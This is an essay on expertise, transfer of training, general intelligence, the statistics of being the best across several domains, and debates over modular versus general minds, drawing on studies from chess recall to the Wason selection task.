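Chase and Simon's experiment had only one master, and he recalled slightly fewer pieces than the beginner on the shuffled boards, apparently by chance. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments with shuffled boards. The strongest players did better than the weakest in 12 of them, all except Chase and Simon's. If skill made no difference, a result that lopsided would occur less than 0.2% of the time. But the advantage was small, since players rated 400 points higher, a large gap, recalled only about one more piece on a shuffled board, compared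 with five more on a board from a real game.

This small advantage is evidence for chunks. A few familiar groups will appear on a shuffled board by accident, and someone who knows 50,000 groups will spot more of them than someone who knows 500. A computer program that had learned chunks from real games showed the same pattern. The advantage is harder to explain if masters rely only on understanding a position's overall plan, because a shuffled board has no plan.

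Other experts have the same kind of memory. *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) reviewed 55 experiments on people such as programmers, musicians, bridge players and taxi drivers. In 49 of them, experts remembered shuffled material from their own field better than novices did. The correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after correcting for unpublished studies. So even within a domain, experts lose much of their advantage when the usual patterns are missing.

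### Whether training in one domain helps in another

*Transfer* is improvement in one task caused by learning another. It is *near* when the tasks are similar, such as using two brands of phone, and *far* when they are different, as when Latin lessons improve a pupil's mathematics. In 1901 the American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles. They got better at this, but improved much less at judging other shapes and sizes. Thorndike and Woodworth proposed that transfer depends on how many elements two tasks share. If they were right, learning chess should help little with anything else, because hardly any other task involves chess positions.

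Chess players do score higher than other people on mental tests, by about half a standard deviation, or seven or eight IQ points. That could be because chess improves their thinking, or because people who already think well are more likely to take up chess and keep playing. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, tried to settle this by combining experiments in which children learned chess or music, or practised tasks that exercise *working memory*, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. The table gives the average benefit on other mental and school tests, in standard deviations:

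| Training | All studies | Passive controls | Active controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | not given | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

The 0.34 figure for chess would equal about five IQ points. But many of the experiments used a *passive* control group, in which children carried on as usual. Children who start something new may do better just because they are excited or adults expect them to improve. An *active* control group gets a different new activity, which should produce the same excitement. Against active controls, the benefit of music shrinks to less than half an IQ point. Near transfer was much more robust. Even against active controls, working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks by 0.44 standard deviations.

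In 2019 Sala, Aksayli and colleagues combined whole meta-analyses in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, adding video games and games that involve exercise. Their data covered almost 22,000 people, including adults and the elderly. The average far transfer from working-memory training was 0.12 standard deviations, but it fell to 0.01 when they counted only studies with active controls and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Near transfer fell only from 0.30 to 0.19. They also explain why so many individual studies had looked promising. A typical study had about 20 people per group, enough to reliably detect only an implausibly large benefit of 0.8 or 0.9 standard deviations. Detecting a benefit of 0.3 would have taken about 175 per group, so many of the positive results were probably flukes.

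Gobet and Sala, in *Cognitive training*, conclude that "Far-transfer effects do not exist." That is too strong, for a few reasons.

Some of the active control groups in studies of music lessons were a harder comparison than they should have been. Bigand and Tillmann (2021), in *Near and far transfer*, re-examined the data from a meta-analysis of these studies by Sala and Gobet. In some studies, the control children practised picking out the sounds in words, and both groups were then tested on that skill. If the music pupils did equally well, it would mean that music had helped as much as direct teaching, not that it had no effect. After removing 21 comparisons of this kind, Bigand and Tillmann found a small benefit of 0.23 standard deviations, or three to four IQ points.

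More recent work on music is also mixed. *Effects of music training on executive functions in preschool children* reports an average gain in working memory of 0.35 standard deviations across eight studies. But *Musical Instrument Practice as Sensorimotor and Motor–Cognitive Skill Training in Healthy Aging* describes a trial in which older adults who learned the piano did no better than others who listened to music.

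Another reason is that far transfer may take time. *The Impact of Working Memory Training on Children's Cognitive and Noncognitive Skills* (Berger, Fehr and colleagues, 2020) found that trained children improved in geometry, reading and fluid intelligence, but that the gains became fully visible only after 12 or 13 months. Three to four years later, the trained children were about 16 percentage points more likely to enter the academic track of secondary school. Sala and colleagues' average of zero can't rule out a delayed benefit like this, because they used only tests given straight after training, as so few studies had followed people for longer. The mutualist theory of *g* would also predict a delay, since a child who can keep more in mind might learn a little more from every lesson. But the 2020 paper is one study against a great many disappointing ones, and others need to repeat it.

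Ordinary schooling is the clearest exception. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated from several large natural experiments and other studies that an extra year of education raises IQ by one to five points. But an earlier study by Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary suggested that education raises scores on particular tests rather than general ability (*g*) itself. If so, the gains would be a large amount of near transfer across many subjects. Overall, weeks or months of practice in one activity seem to do little for unrelated ones, and the remaining dispute is about small or slow effects.

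### The racetrack study

If expertise is mostly stored knowledge, someone with an average IQ should be able to become an expert in a complicated domain. In *A Day at the Races* (1986), Ceci and Liker looked for such people among men who regularly bet on horses. They classed 14 men as experts and 16 as non-experts, based on how well the men could predict from the horses' records which ones would start with the best odds. The experts' average IQ was 100.8, and the non-experts' was 99.3.

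The experts combined many facts about each horse, and the weight they gave to one fact depended on the others. A slow finish, for instance, counts less against a horse that had to run around the outside of the field. Ceci and Liker concluded that this kind of reasoning did not depend on IQ.

Douglas Detterman and Kathleen Spry reanalysed the results in 1988. They found that IQ correlated 0.35 with success at picking the top horse among the experts, or 0.59 after correcting for measurement error, and −0.25 among the non-experts (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald, 2019, *Domain-General Models of Expertise*). These figures cast doubt on Ceci and Liker's conclusion but don't establish the opposite, because with only 14 experts, a correlation of 0.35 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7.

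The study is therefore nearly useless for measuring how much IQ helps at the racetrack. But a small sample can show that something is possible, and the experts as a group had average IQs and were good at a difficult task. In a follow-up, *A day at the stock market*, Ceci, Rosenblum and de Bruyn reported that this sort of knowledge does not transfer to unfamiliar situations until someone points out the similarities. People may therefore fail to transfer knowledge partly because they don't notice that they already know something useful.

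### General ability as a predictor of learning and work

However, a lot of evidence shows that people who do well on general mental tests tend to learn new things faster in almost any field researchers have examined. Hambrick and colleagues report that scores on the US military's tests for recruits correlate at about 0.5 with performance in job training.

It is less clear whether ability still matters once people are skilled. In 2016 Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues combined 19 studies of chess and found an average correlation of 0.22 between mental ability and chess skill, which corresponds to about 5% of the variance. For fluid intelligence, the correlation was 0.33 among unranked players but only 0.10 among ranked ones. This difference might come from age or from the way the researchers measured skill, rather than from intelligence mattering less to skilled players, because nearly all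 the unranked players were children who had taken a chess test and nearly all the ranked ones were adults with official ratings. Ranked players are also a selected group, which by itself lowers a correlation.

General abilities don't clearly become less important with expertise in other games and skills either. In a study of 263 players of the board game Go, fluid reasoning correlated with choosing good moves at 0.21 among beginners and 0.27 among experts. Tests of the same abilities that used Go positions correlated with move choice much more strongly, at 0.46 on average. Among pianists, deliberate practice accounted for 45% of the variance in sight-reading and working memory for another 7.4%. Working memory helped about as much however much they had practised. However, two small groups of elite Korean Go players had average IQs of about 93, roughly eight points below the people they were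 compared with. They also had less schooling, which may have lowered their scores, but a high IQ can't be a strict requirement for playing Go very well.

Employers have collected much more data than chess researchers. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation between general ability and job performance at 0.51, and for two decades many psychologists treated this as one of the firmest results in their field. Paul Sackett and colleagues revised it to 0.31 in 2022. The dispute is about how much to raise the observed correlation to account for employers selecting high scorers. Sackett's team argued that earlier researchers had raised it too much, because most of the studies tested existing employees who had not been hired based on their scores. In 2023 Sackett and others estimated the correlation at about 0.22 using studies from this century. Some psychologists reply that the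 new corrections are too small.

The 2022 revision cuts the share of variance that ability accounts for from 26% to 10%. It also changes the ranking of hiring methods. Tests of what applicants already know about the job correlate 0.40 with performance, which makes them a better predictor than general ability. The measure of performance matters too, since most studies rely on supervisors' opinions. Andrew Vinchur and colleagues found in 1998 that general ability correlated 0.40 with supervisors' ratings of salespeople but only 0.04 with how much they sold.

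The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley started in 1971, is better evidence about very able people. It gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, an American test for university applicants several years older, and has followed the high scorers ever since. In 2013, Harrison Kell, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported on 320 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning. By age 38, 44% of them had doctorates, compared with 1 or 2% of American adults.

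The balance between their mathematical and verbal scores mattered as well as the level. In 2007 Gregory Park, Lubinski and Benbow studied 2,409 participants from the top 1%. Those who had been better at mathematics than at verbal reasoning were more likely to earn patents and science doctorates, while those with the opposite pattern were more likely to write books and work in the humanities. The study can't separate the effect of ability from the effects of everything that came with it, such as educated parents and special courses. But two hours of testing at 13 predicted achievements decades later in a wide range of fields, which would be odd if there were no broad ability to learn.

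### How learning can be general when skill is not

These findings are compatible if ability affects how fast people learn, while what they learn stays in its own domain. Sala and colleagues suggest this to explain why some people excel in several fields even though skills hardly transfer between them.

Suppose Anna learns three useful patterns an hour in any domain and Ben learns two. If both spend 5,000 hours on chess, Anna will know 15,000 chess patterns and Ben 10,000, so she will probably win. The same would happen if they both studied law. A researcher who compared many people like them, with equal practice, would find that general ability predicts success in both domains. But if Anna spends her 5,000 hours on law, she will know no chess patterns, and Ben will beat her easily. She would still learn chess at three patterns an hour, no faster than before she studied law, so a researcher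 testing for transfer would find none.

The example also explains why measures of specific knowledge often predict skill better than IQ does. Anna learns only one and a half times as fast as Ben, while the time people spend on chess ranges from none to tens of thousands of hours. The example simplifies how people learn, since the precocious children did not learn everything equally fast and practice eventually brings smaller returns. But in the example, a modest general advantage in learning is enough to produce both sets of results.

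### Trusting experts, and experts outside their field

If skill is this specific, everyone is a novice at most things, including people who are brilliant at something else. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in his 1985 paper *Epistemic Dependence* that relying on other people is often more rational than thinking for oneself, and that experts have to do it too. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, which measured the lifetime of a type of subatomic particle. No single author could have done all the work, and none had the skills to check all of it.

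Hardwig thought that someone could have good reason to believe an expert without having any of the evidence for the expert's belief. But when experts disagree, a novice still has to decide whom to believe. Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) discusses five kinds of evidence that a novice could use: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

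A novice often can't follow experts' arguments and can only see who answers objections more readily, which may just show who is the better debater. Counting how many people agree with an expert can also mislead. Goldman argued that if a guru's followers believe whatever he tells them, their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own word. David Coady replied in 2006 that this isn't always true, because followers may have had good reasons for choosing that guru over another, so their choice is some evidence in his favor.

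Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence of expertise. A novice can't calculate when the next solar eclipse will occur, but can go outside on the predicted day and look. Somebody who gets many such predictions right probably knows things the novice doesn't. This test works well for astronomers and car mechanics, but much less well in fields where the predictions are vague or take fifty years to come true, and those are often the fields where experts disagree most.

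A good track record in one subject is also weak evidence of expertise in another. Nathan Ballantyne's 2019 paper *Epistemic Trespassing* discusses experts who judge questions outside their field. One example is Linus Pauling, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry and later insisted that large doses of vitamin C could treat colds and cancer. Medical trials did not support these claims. Such people may lack the other field's evidence, its skills, or both. They also have difficulty noticing their mistakes, because recognising a mistake in medicine takes much the same knowledge as avoiding it. Socrates attributed a similar error to the craftsmen.

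Ballantyne accepts that trespassers' skills sometimes carry over to another field, but thinks they need evidence that theirs do. The research on transfer supports him, since far transfer is rare enough that nobody should assume it. Jamie Carlin Watson replied in 2022 that experts are entitled to cross boundaries more often than Ballantyne allows. Many important questions span several fields. Whether to close schools during an epidemic, for example, depends on virology, economics and child development, and nobody could comment if they first had to master all three.

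Thorndike and Woodworth's idea of shared elements suggests judging these cases by how much of what the question requires the expert already uses at work. A statistician who has never treated a patient may be well qualified to say that a drug trial was too small, because sample sizes work the same way in medicine, but is a novice about which side effects to look for. Pauling knew a great deal about the chemistry of vitamin C, but finding out whether it cures colds mostly requires evidence from people who take it.

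## The odds that one person is the best at several things

People who learn quickly have an advantage in almost any domain, so one of them could in principle be the best in every domain. The odds depend on the number of people and domains, and on how strongly abilities in different domains correlate.

Suppose first that the abilities are uncorrelated. Among 1,000 people, the best chess player has a 1 in 1,000 chance of also being the best at diagnosis and a separate 1 in 1,000 chance of being the best at navigation, so the chance that one person is the best at all three is one in a million. In general, the chance that one of *n* people is the best in all *k* domains is n^(1−k), because someone must be the best in the first domain, and that person has a 1 in *n* chance of being the best in each of the others.

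This is too pessimistic for mental abilities, since tests of them typically correlate at about 0.3.

### Two correlated abilities

Now suppose that a million people vary in two abilities, both normally distributed (following the bell curve), with a correlation of *r* between them. On average, the best person in the first ability scores 4.86 standard deviations above the mean, according to the formulas in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a page by the writer Gwern. The best guess for that person's score in the second ability is *r* times as much. At a correlation of 0.5, this is 2.43 standard deviations above the mean, which is high, but about 7,500 of the million people score higher.

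The champion may do better or worse than the best guess. The last column of the table, calculated numerically for the normal distribution, allows for this.

| Correlation | Champion's expected score in the second ability | People above that score | Chance that the champion wins both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 500,000 | 0.0001% |
| 0.3 | 1.46 | 72,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 2.43 | 7,500 | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 4.38 | 6 | 20% |
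| 0.95 | 4.62 | 2 | 35% |

Different abilities rarely correlate as highly as 0.9. Even at Spearman's preparatory school, the highest correlation was 0.83, between classics and French. For more typical pairs of abilities, the chance that the same person is the best of a million people at both is well under 1%, and adding a third ability can only lower it. If abilities correlate less among very able people, as the law of diminishing returns implies, the chance is lower still.

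One person is much more likely to be the best at two things in a small group. With two people and a correlation of 0.5 between the abilities, the person who is better at one has a two-in-three chance of being better at the other. In Gwern's simulations, an even chance of the same person being best at both requires a correlation of about 0.78 among ten people and 0.92 among 193. So it is not very surprising if one child is the best in a small class at both reading and arithmetic, but that child will probably not be the best at both in a larger school.

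If two abilities correlate at 0.95, the chance that the same person is the best of a million people at both is about a third. Even at a correlation of 0.5, the chance is thousands of times higher than 1 in a million. It falls towards zero as the group grows, but much more slowly than it would if the abilities were uncorrelated. Gwern's page is therefore too strong when it describes this outcome as nearly impossible even at 0.95, and when it says the chance approaches 1 in *n* as the group size *n* grows.

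### Why the extremes separate

The same thing happens outside mental tests. Scott Alexander's 2018 essay *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* includes a graph of arm strength and grip strength, which are strongly correlated. The person with the strongest arm has a very strong grip, but a couple of others have clearly stronger grips.

One possible reason is that a helpful trait becomes harmful in excess. Very tall basketball players may lose agility, for example. Gregory Lewis, in *Why the tails come apart* (2014), accepts that such hidden trade-offs are common but thinks the pattern is too widespread for them to explain fully. He gives a simpler explanation that needs no trade-offs.

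Suppose wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and the two are unrelated. In Lewis's example, ten people are four standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, and about 500 are three above it. On average, the most conscientious of the ten will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean in conscientiousness, and the most conscientious of the 500 about 3.0. The combined score is therefore 5.5 for the richest person in the cleverer group and 6.0 for the richest in the larger one. The cleverer group is still wealthier on average, but it is so small that somebody slightly less clever is likely to score higher on the other traits that affect wealth.

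A reader commenting on the essay points out that selection can even make two abilities look opposed. If a university admits students with roughly the same total score in mathematics and verbal reasoning, those who are better at one will tend to be worse at the other, even though the two correlate positively among all applicants. For the same reason, people who know only successful mathematicians and novelists might conclude that mathematical talent harms writing.

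Sibuya (1960), in *Bivariate extreme statistics, I*, gave the mathematical condition for the extremes of two variables to stop coinciding in the limit. For two abilities, the condition is that the share of people in the top fraction of one who are also in the same top fraction of the other falls to zero as that fraction gets smaller. According to *Bivariate Extreme Statistics, II*, he applied the condition to pairs of normal variables, which satisfy it whenever their correlation is below 1.

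If two abilities have a correlation of 0.5, about 32% of the people in the top tenth for one are also in the top tenth for the other. The figure is 13% for the top hundredth, 5% for the top thousandth and 0.4% for the top millionth. With no correlation, the figures would be 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.0001%. The overlap therefore shrinks as the standard rises, but it grows relative to what chance alone would produce.

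### When the extremes stay together

Sibuya's result describes the limit as a group grows infinitely large, so it may not apply to any real group if the correlation is close enough to 1. *Maxima of normal random vectors* (1989) shows that if the correlation approaches 1 quickly enough as the group grows, the two maxima never become independent. Among a million people, the best person at one skill would have an even chance of being the best at the other if the correlation were between 0.97 and 0.98. Two different skills would rarely correlate that highly, though two forms of the same test might.

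The result can also fail if the abilities share a cause with a *heavy tail*, where a few people have far more of it than anyone else. Suppose an author's sales of novels and of cookbooks both depend mainly on fame, and the most famous author is ten times as famous as the next. That author will probably sell the most of both. Under a normal distribution, such people almost never occur. *Second-order expansions for maxima of dynamic bivariate normal copulas* (2017) calls this the biggest weakness of the normal model, because anyone who uses it to manage risks may underestimate the chance of two extreme events happening together.

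It is hard to tell which model suits mental abilities at the very top. IQ scores follow a bell curve because psychologists scale them that way. Even if each ability follows one, two abilities may be more strongly related among the best people than the normal model implies. The table's figures are reasonable estimates for ordinary abilities, but could be far too low for achievements that depend heavily on something like fame or money.

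### How many people nobody dominates

An all-round champion matches or beats everyone else in every domain. If there is no such champion, there will be several people whom no single rival matches or beats in every domain.

Suppose 1,000 people have unrelated abilities in two domains and are listed from best to worst in the first. A person is undominated if nobody beats them in both domains. Only people higher on the list could do that, so a person is undominated if they beat everyone above them in the second domain. The person in tenth place has a 1 in 10 chance of being the best of the top ten in the second domain, the person in eleventh place has a 1 in 11 chance of being the best of the top eleven, and so on. The average number of undominated people is the sum of these chances, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000, or about 7.5.

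With a third domain, more people are undominated. The list still ranks people by the first domain, so the person in tenth place is undominated as long as none of the nine people above them is better in both of the other domains. On average, 2.9 of the top ten are undominated when compared only on those two domains, so the tenth person's chance is 29%, up from 10% with two domains. Adding up the chances for all 1,000 people gives an average of about 29 undominated people. With five independent domains the average is about 157, and with ten it is about 765.

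Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, approximate the number of undominated people in a large group as (ln *n*)^(*d*−1)/(*d*−1)!, where *n* is the number of people and *d* is the number of domains. For 1,000 people and three domains, this gives 24, which is somewhat too low for a group of this size. They also prove that almost no one is dominated once the number of independent domains exceeds about 2.9 ln *n*, which is about 20 domains for 1,000 people and only 40 for a million.

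The figure of 20 is easy to check. The probability that one person beats another in all 20 domains is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. There are about a million ways to pick a winner and a loser from 1,000 people, so on average the group will contain about one case of domination.

Positive correlations between domains reduce these numbers, while trade-offs increase them. If the correlation is perfect, only one person is undominated. *Multivariate records based on dominance* (2010) analyses a model in which each person's scores cannot add up to more than a fixed total, as if everyone had a limited amount of time to divide between domains. The number of undominated people then grows as a power of the population instead of a power of its logarithm. With three domains and 1,000 people, about 240 are undominated.

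So anyone who lists enough unrelated skills can probably say truthfully that nobody dominates them.

### The decathlon

The decathlon combines ten athletic events into one total, so an athlete can win overall while losing most of the events. Markus Rooth of Norway won the men's decathlon at the 2024 Olympics with 8,796 points. He shared the best height in the pole vault, but seven other men had the best marks in the remaining nine events, and he came 14th in the 100 metres.

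Leo Neugebauer of Germany won the decathlon at the 2025 World Championships with the best mark in only one event, the discus. Ayden Owens-Delerme of Puerto Rico led the 100 metres, the 400 metres and the hurdles but lost by 20 points, which the German broadcaster DW described as the narrowest winning margin in the history of the championships. Owens-Delerme would have won if the prize had gone to the man who was best in the most events, as in Hippias's second boast. Some winners lead more events than Neugebauer did, but Bryan Clay had only four of the ten best marks when he won the world title in 2005.

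Decathletes also compete only with each other. Rooth ran the 100 metres in 10.71 seconds, while every finalist in the specialists' race at the same Olympics ran it in under 10.

The comparison with mental abilities is imperfect because throwing and distance running favour different bodies, and there is no equally obvious conflict between, say, vocabulary and arithmetic. Decathletes are also highly selected and train for their total score, so most have no reason to perfect one event at the expense of the others.

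### People who achieve in more than one field

Researchers disagree on what counts as a *polymath*, a person accomplished in several fields. *Creative Polymathy and the COVID-19 Crisis* (2020) lists definitions based on knowledge, ability, personality and creative achievement, among others. In *Creative activity and accomplishment as indicators of polymathy*, Abdulla Alabbasi, Runco and Ayoub (2024) apply the term to anyone who performs creatively in more than one domain, which is a much lower standard than being the best in two.

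By that standard, breadth is fairly common among successful people. According to Abdulla Alabbasi and colleagues, earlier studies of adults found that polymaths often have creative hobbies that support their professional work. Robert Root-Bernstein and others reported in 2008 that Nobel laureates in the sciences were more likely than ordinary scientists to have an artistic hobby. This doesn't show that the hobby caused the scientific success, since energy or wealth could explain both. Physicists who paint are also rarely among the best painters.

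People with many interests may not differ from others mainly in ability. In *Beyond Grades* (2026), polymathy was associated with temperament and interests but not with school grades. The study measured polymathy as a trait with a questionnaire, so it is better evidence about who is drawn to several fields than about who excels in them.

Reaching the top of two fields is much rarer. Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and in Chemistry in 1911, and by 2025 nobody else had won in two different sciences. Both of her prizes were for work on radioactivity, so her two fields shared much of the same knowledge. A chemist who also wanted to be the best novelist would have to find time for thousands more hours of practice, which the calculations above leave out. They also leave out an opposite effect, which is that success in one field can bring the money and reputation needed to enter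 another.

### Agents from outside the population

All these odds apply to agents from the same population. They don't apply to an adult who joins a class of five-year-olds. The adult will probably be the best at reading, arithmetic and drawing, however weakly those abilities correlate among the children.

In the example of a million people, the best person in each ability is about 4.86 standard deviations above the mean. A newcomer who was seven standard deviations above the mean in every ability would almost certainly be the best at all of them, even if the abilities were unrelated among everyone else. So one human is unlikely to be the best at everything, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to another species or a machine whose abilities don't follow the human distribution.

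## Specialised and general abilities in humans, other animals and possible extraterrestrials

Other species are the closest real examples of agents outside the human population. A bird or an ape might beat every person at one or many tasks because its abilities evolved separately from ours. How far one species could lead in everything depends partly on whether natural selection tends to produce minds with specialised parts or general ones.

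### Fodor's modules

In 1983 the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that part of the mind consists of *modules*, specialised systems that each handle one kind of input, such as colours, faces or the grammar of speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists the nine features he used to identify them, and a system must have most of these to count as a module. Modules usually work within half a second. They also work automatically, so English speakers can't hear spoken English as mere noise. They develop on a typical schedule, and brain damage can destroy one and spare the rest, as when people stop recognising faces but otherwise see normally.

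The most important feature is *encapsulation*, meaning a module can't use information from the rest of the mind. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. They still look unequal to someone who has just measured them.

Fodor thought that reasoning and planning could not work like this. When people decide what to believe, anything they know might be relevant, and he wrote that "in principle, our botany constrains our astronomy". People also judge how well a new belief fits with all their others. A system limited to its own small store of information could do neither. Fodor therefore believed that specialised senses supply information to a general reasoning system.

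Even the senses are less sealed off than Fodor supposed. People who see one flash while hearing two beeps often report two flashes. Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer illusion also varies between cultures, and some hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari are nearly immune to it. The second finding is weaker evidence against him, because childhood experience might shape a module that is sealed off from then on.

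### The argument that the whole mind is specialised

Leda Cosmides, a psychologist, and John Tooby, an anthropologist, went much further than Fodor and argued that reasoning is specialised too. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection produced the human mind.
2. Our ancestors survived and reproduced by solving certain problems over and over, such as finding food, choosing mates and avoiding predators.
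3. Specialised mechanisms solve such problems faster and more reliably than general ones, so selection favoured them.
4. The mind therefore probably consists of many specialised mechanisms.

Most of the dispute is about the third premise. In *Origins of domain specificity*, Cosmides and Tooby (1994) illustrate it with vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. A monkey should climb a tree to escape a leopard, dive into the bushes to escape an eagle, and stand up and search the grass for a snake. If there were only one general alarm, a monkey that heard it would not know which of these to do.

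They also make a stronger claim, that a mind with only general mechanisms could not have kept our ancestors alive. They give three reasons.

One argument for specialised intelligence is that success means different things in different domains. Animals should avoid mating with close relatives but should sometimes help them, so an animal that learned to avoid its relatives in one setting and did so everywhere would do badly. This is a better argument for specialised motives than for specialised intelligence. Evolution could supply separate signals such as hunger, pain and disgust, while a single learning system learns how to get food and avoid injury.

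Another argument for specialised abilities is that nobody lives long enough to learn some of the relevant facts. In 1964, the biologist William Hamilton published a rule that a tendency to help relatives can spread if the helper's loss is less than the relative's gain multiplied by their relatedness, which is a half for full siblings. Suppose a woman would have one fewer child if she helped her brother. Selection favours helping if he gains three children, since half of three is more than one, but not if he gains an average of 1.5. She can't observe these effects, which take generations to add up. Her mother won't teach her the rule either, because selection favours mothers who encourage her to help whenever her brother gains more than she loses. This is good evidence that people inherit some of their preferences, but they could still use general methods of reasoning to act on them.

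The remaining reason is that a general system would have too many possibilities to consider. A hunter who chooses among ten actions at each of ten steps has ten billion possible plans, and checking a thousand of them a second would take almost four months. But as the philosopher Richard Samuels pointed out, a system can have access to a lot of information without searching all of it. General rules of thumb, such as trying what worked last time, shorten the search in any domain.

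In 1994 Cosmides and Tooby found it hard to imagine a general system that could solve any of the problems hunter-gatherers faced. Such a system is easier to imagine now because AI models can learn to write, program and prove theorems by much the same method, although they train on far more text than anyone could read.

Samuels also suggested that the mind might have a few general devices that draw on a library of specialised programs. Chess masters are a good example of how people could acquire such a library, because nobody evolved to recognise 50,000 patterns of chess pieces. Cosmides and Tooby accept that some mechanisms may be general, as long as specialised ones surround them. This position is much easier to defend than the claim that the mind has only specialised parts.

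People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which is some evidence against completely separate mechanisms. But modules that share components could produce the same correlations, as in the sampling explanation of *g*.

### Looking for cheaters with four cards

Cosmides looked for a specialised mechanism using a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966. Four cards show A, B, 2 and 5, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must pick the cards they need to turn over to check the rule "If there is an A on one side, there is a 2 on the other". The answer is A and 5, because only an A paired with a different number would break the rule. More than 80% of people get it wrong, usually by choosing A and 2, or just A.

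The puzzle is much easier when the cards represent drinkers in a bar and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18. Most people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. Familiarity could explain this, so Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, made up rules that no student could have met before. One was that any man who eats cassava root must have a tattooed face. In one version of the story, cassava was a rationed luxury that men had to earn by getting a tattoo. In another, the rule only described which foods were available where tattooed men lived.

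Each experiment had 24 Harvard students. The first used laws and the second used private bargains. The table gives the percentage who chose the right two cards:

| Type of rule | Laws | Private bargains |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar exchange | 75% | 71% |
| Unfamiliar description | 21% | 25% |
| Abstract rule | 25% | 29% |
| Familiar description | 46% | 38% |

Cosmides then reversed the rules, as in "If a man has a tattoo on his face, then he eats cassava root." Logically, one should now check the tattooed man and the man who isn't eating cassava. Someone looking for cheaters would still check the man eating cassava and the man without a tattoo. In two experiments, 67% and 75% of the students chose the possible cheaters, and only one of 48 gave the logical answer. Cosmides concluded that people have a specialised mechanism for reasoning about exchanges, which helps them detect cheaters.

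In 1995, Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto argued instead that people pick whichever cards seem most relevant once they have understood the story. On this account, any story should make the puzzle easier if the exception to the rule is easy to picture and worth knowing about.

Sperber and Girotto (2002), in *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?*, describe a test with two versions, neither of which involved cheating. In the first, a prince who believes in free markets boasts that if a person in his country is of working age, that person has a job. A working-age person without a job would refute the boast, and this exception is easy to picture because everyone knows what unemployment is. In this version, 70% of people chose the right cards. When the prince said instead that people over 65 had no job, only 25% chose correctly.

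In another experiment, Girotto and others used the rule that travellers to East Africa must have a cholera vaccination. When the rule was in force, 62% of people looked for travellers who might have broken it. When the story said that the rule no longer applied, only 15% did, and 71% looked for travellers who might have had the vaccination needlessly. A cheater-detecting mechanism could explain why people stopped looking for rule-breakers, but not why so many checked the vaccinated person instead of the unvaccinated one.

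Sperber and Girotto also have an explanation for the reversed rules. A person who hears "If you give me your watch, I'll give you $10" naturally assumes there will be no $10 without the watch. If the students took the reversed rule to work in both directions, their answers were sensible and needed no special logic.

Other critics thought that people were good at checking any rule about what someone must do, a point that *A cheater-detection module?* also makes. Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010), in *Adaptive specializations, social exchange, and the evolution of human intelligence*, tested this by changing small details. When a tribe's law required people to wear a red rock on the ankle if they went out at night, 80% of students chose the right cards. Only 52% did when the law applied to staying at home, and 44% when it applied to taking out the rubbish, neither of which is much of a benefit.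 In a story about places at a good school, 68% were right when mothers might have cheated for their own children, but only 27% were when absent-minded volunteers might have made mistakes.

So people clearly don't check all such rules equally well. The results are less of a problem for Sperber's explanation, because a mother who cheats is a more noteworthy exception than a volunteer who gets muddled. The card task shows that reasoning depends heavily on its subject matter, but it probably can't show whether a dedicated mechanism is responsible. Brain damage might be better evidence. Cosmides and colleagues cite a case in which it impaired reasoning about exchanges but not about safety precautions. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that such deficits come with other social impairments.

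Both sides of this dispute believe the mind is specialised. Sperber (2001), in *In defense of massive modularity*, recalls proposing the "extremist thesis" that the mind is modular throughout. He and Girotto think the sense of relevance also comes from a module, which evolved for understanding what other people mean.

### When general learning is worth the cost

A fixed response works well only while conditions stay as they were when it evolved. Suppose an animal with a fixed way of foraging finds ten units of food on a normal day and two on an unusual one. A rival that learns finds seven on either, because learning takes time and a larger brain uses more energy. Learning is better on average if more than three days in eight are unusual. But it would not help if conditions changed faster than the rival could learn.

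In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) likewise argues that general intelligence suits places with rapid change, social competition and unpredictable food supplies, but is wasteful in stable ones. The human brain is about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy at rest. Klotz cites a 2007 study in which bird species with relatively large brains had lower death rates, as one would expect if flexible behaviour helps animals cope with new dangers. However, horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without general intelligence, while *Homo sapiens* has existed for only about 300,000 years. The comparison is unfair to humans, because horseshoe crabs are a group of species and humans are only one, but it does show that a lineage can last a very long time without being clever.

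Cosmides and Tooby object that natural selection can't prepare a species for problems its ancestors never met. But if our ancestors kept meeting new problems, novelty was a recurring problem, and selection could have favoured ways of dealing with it. *Domains, Brains and Evolution* tentatively suggests that several related pressures acting together could produce fairly general mechanisms. It also questions whether there is always a firm line between general and specific mechanisms. For example, a memory for places that helps an animal find food, water and its way home could reasonably be called general or specific.

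### General factors in other animals

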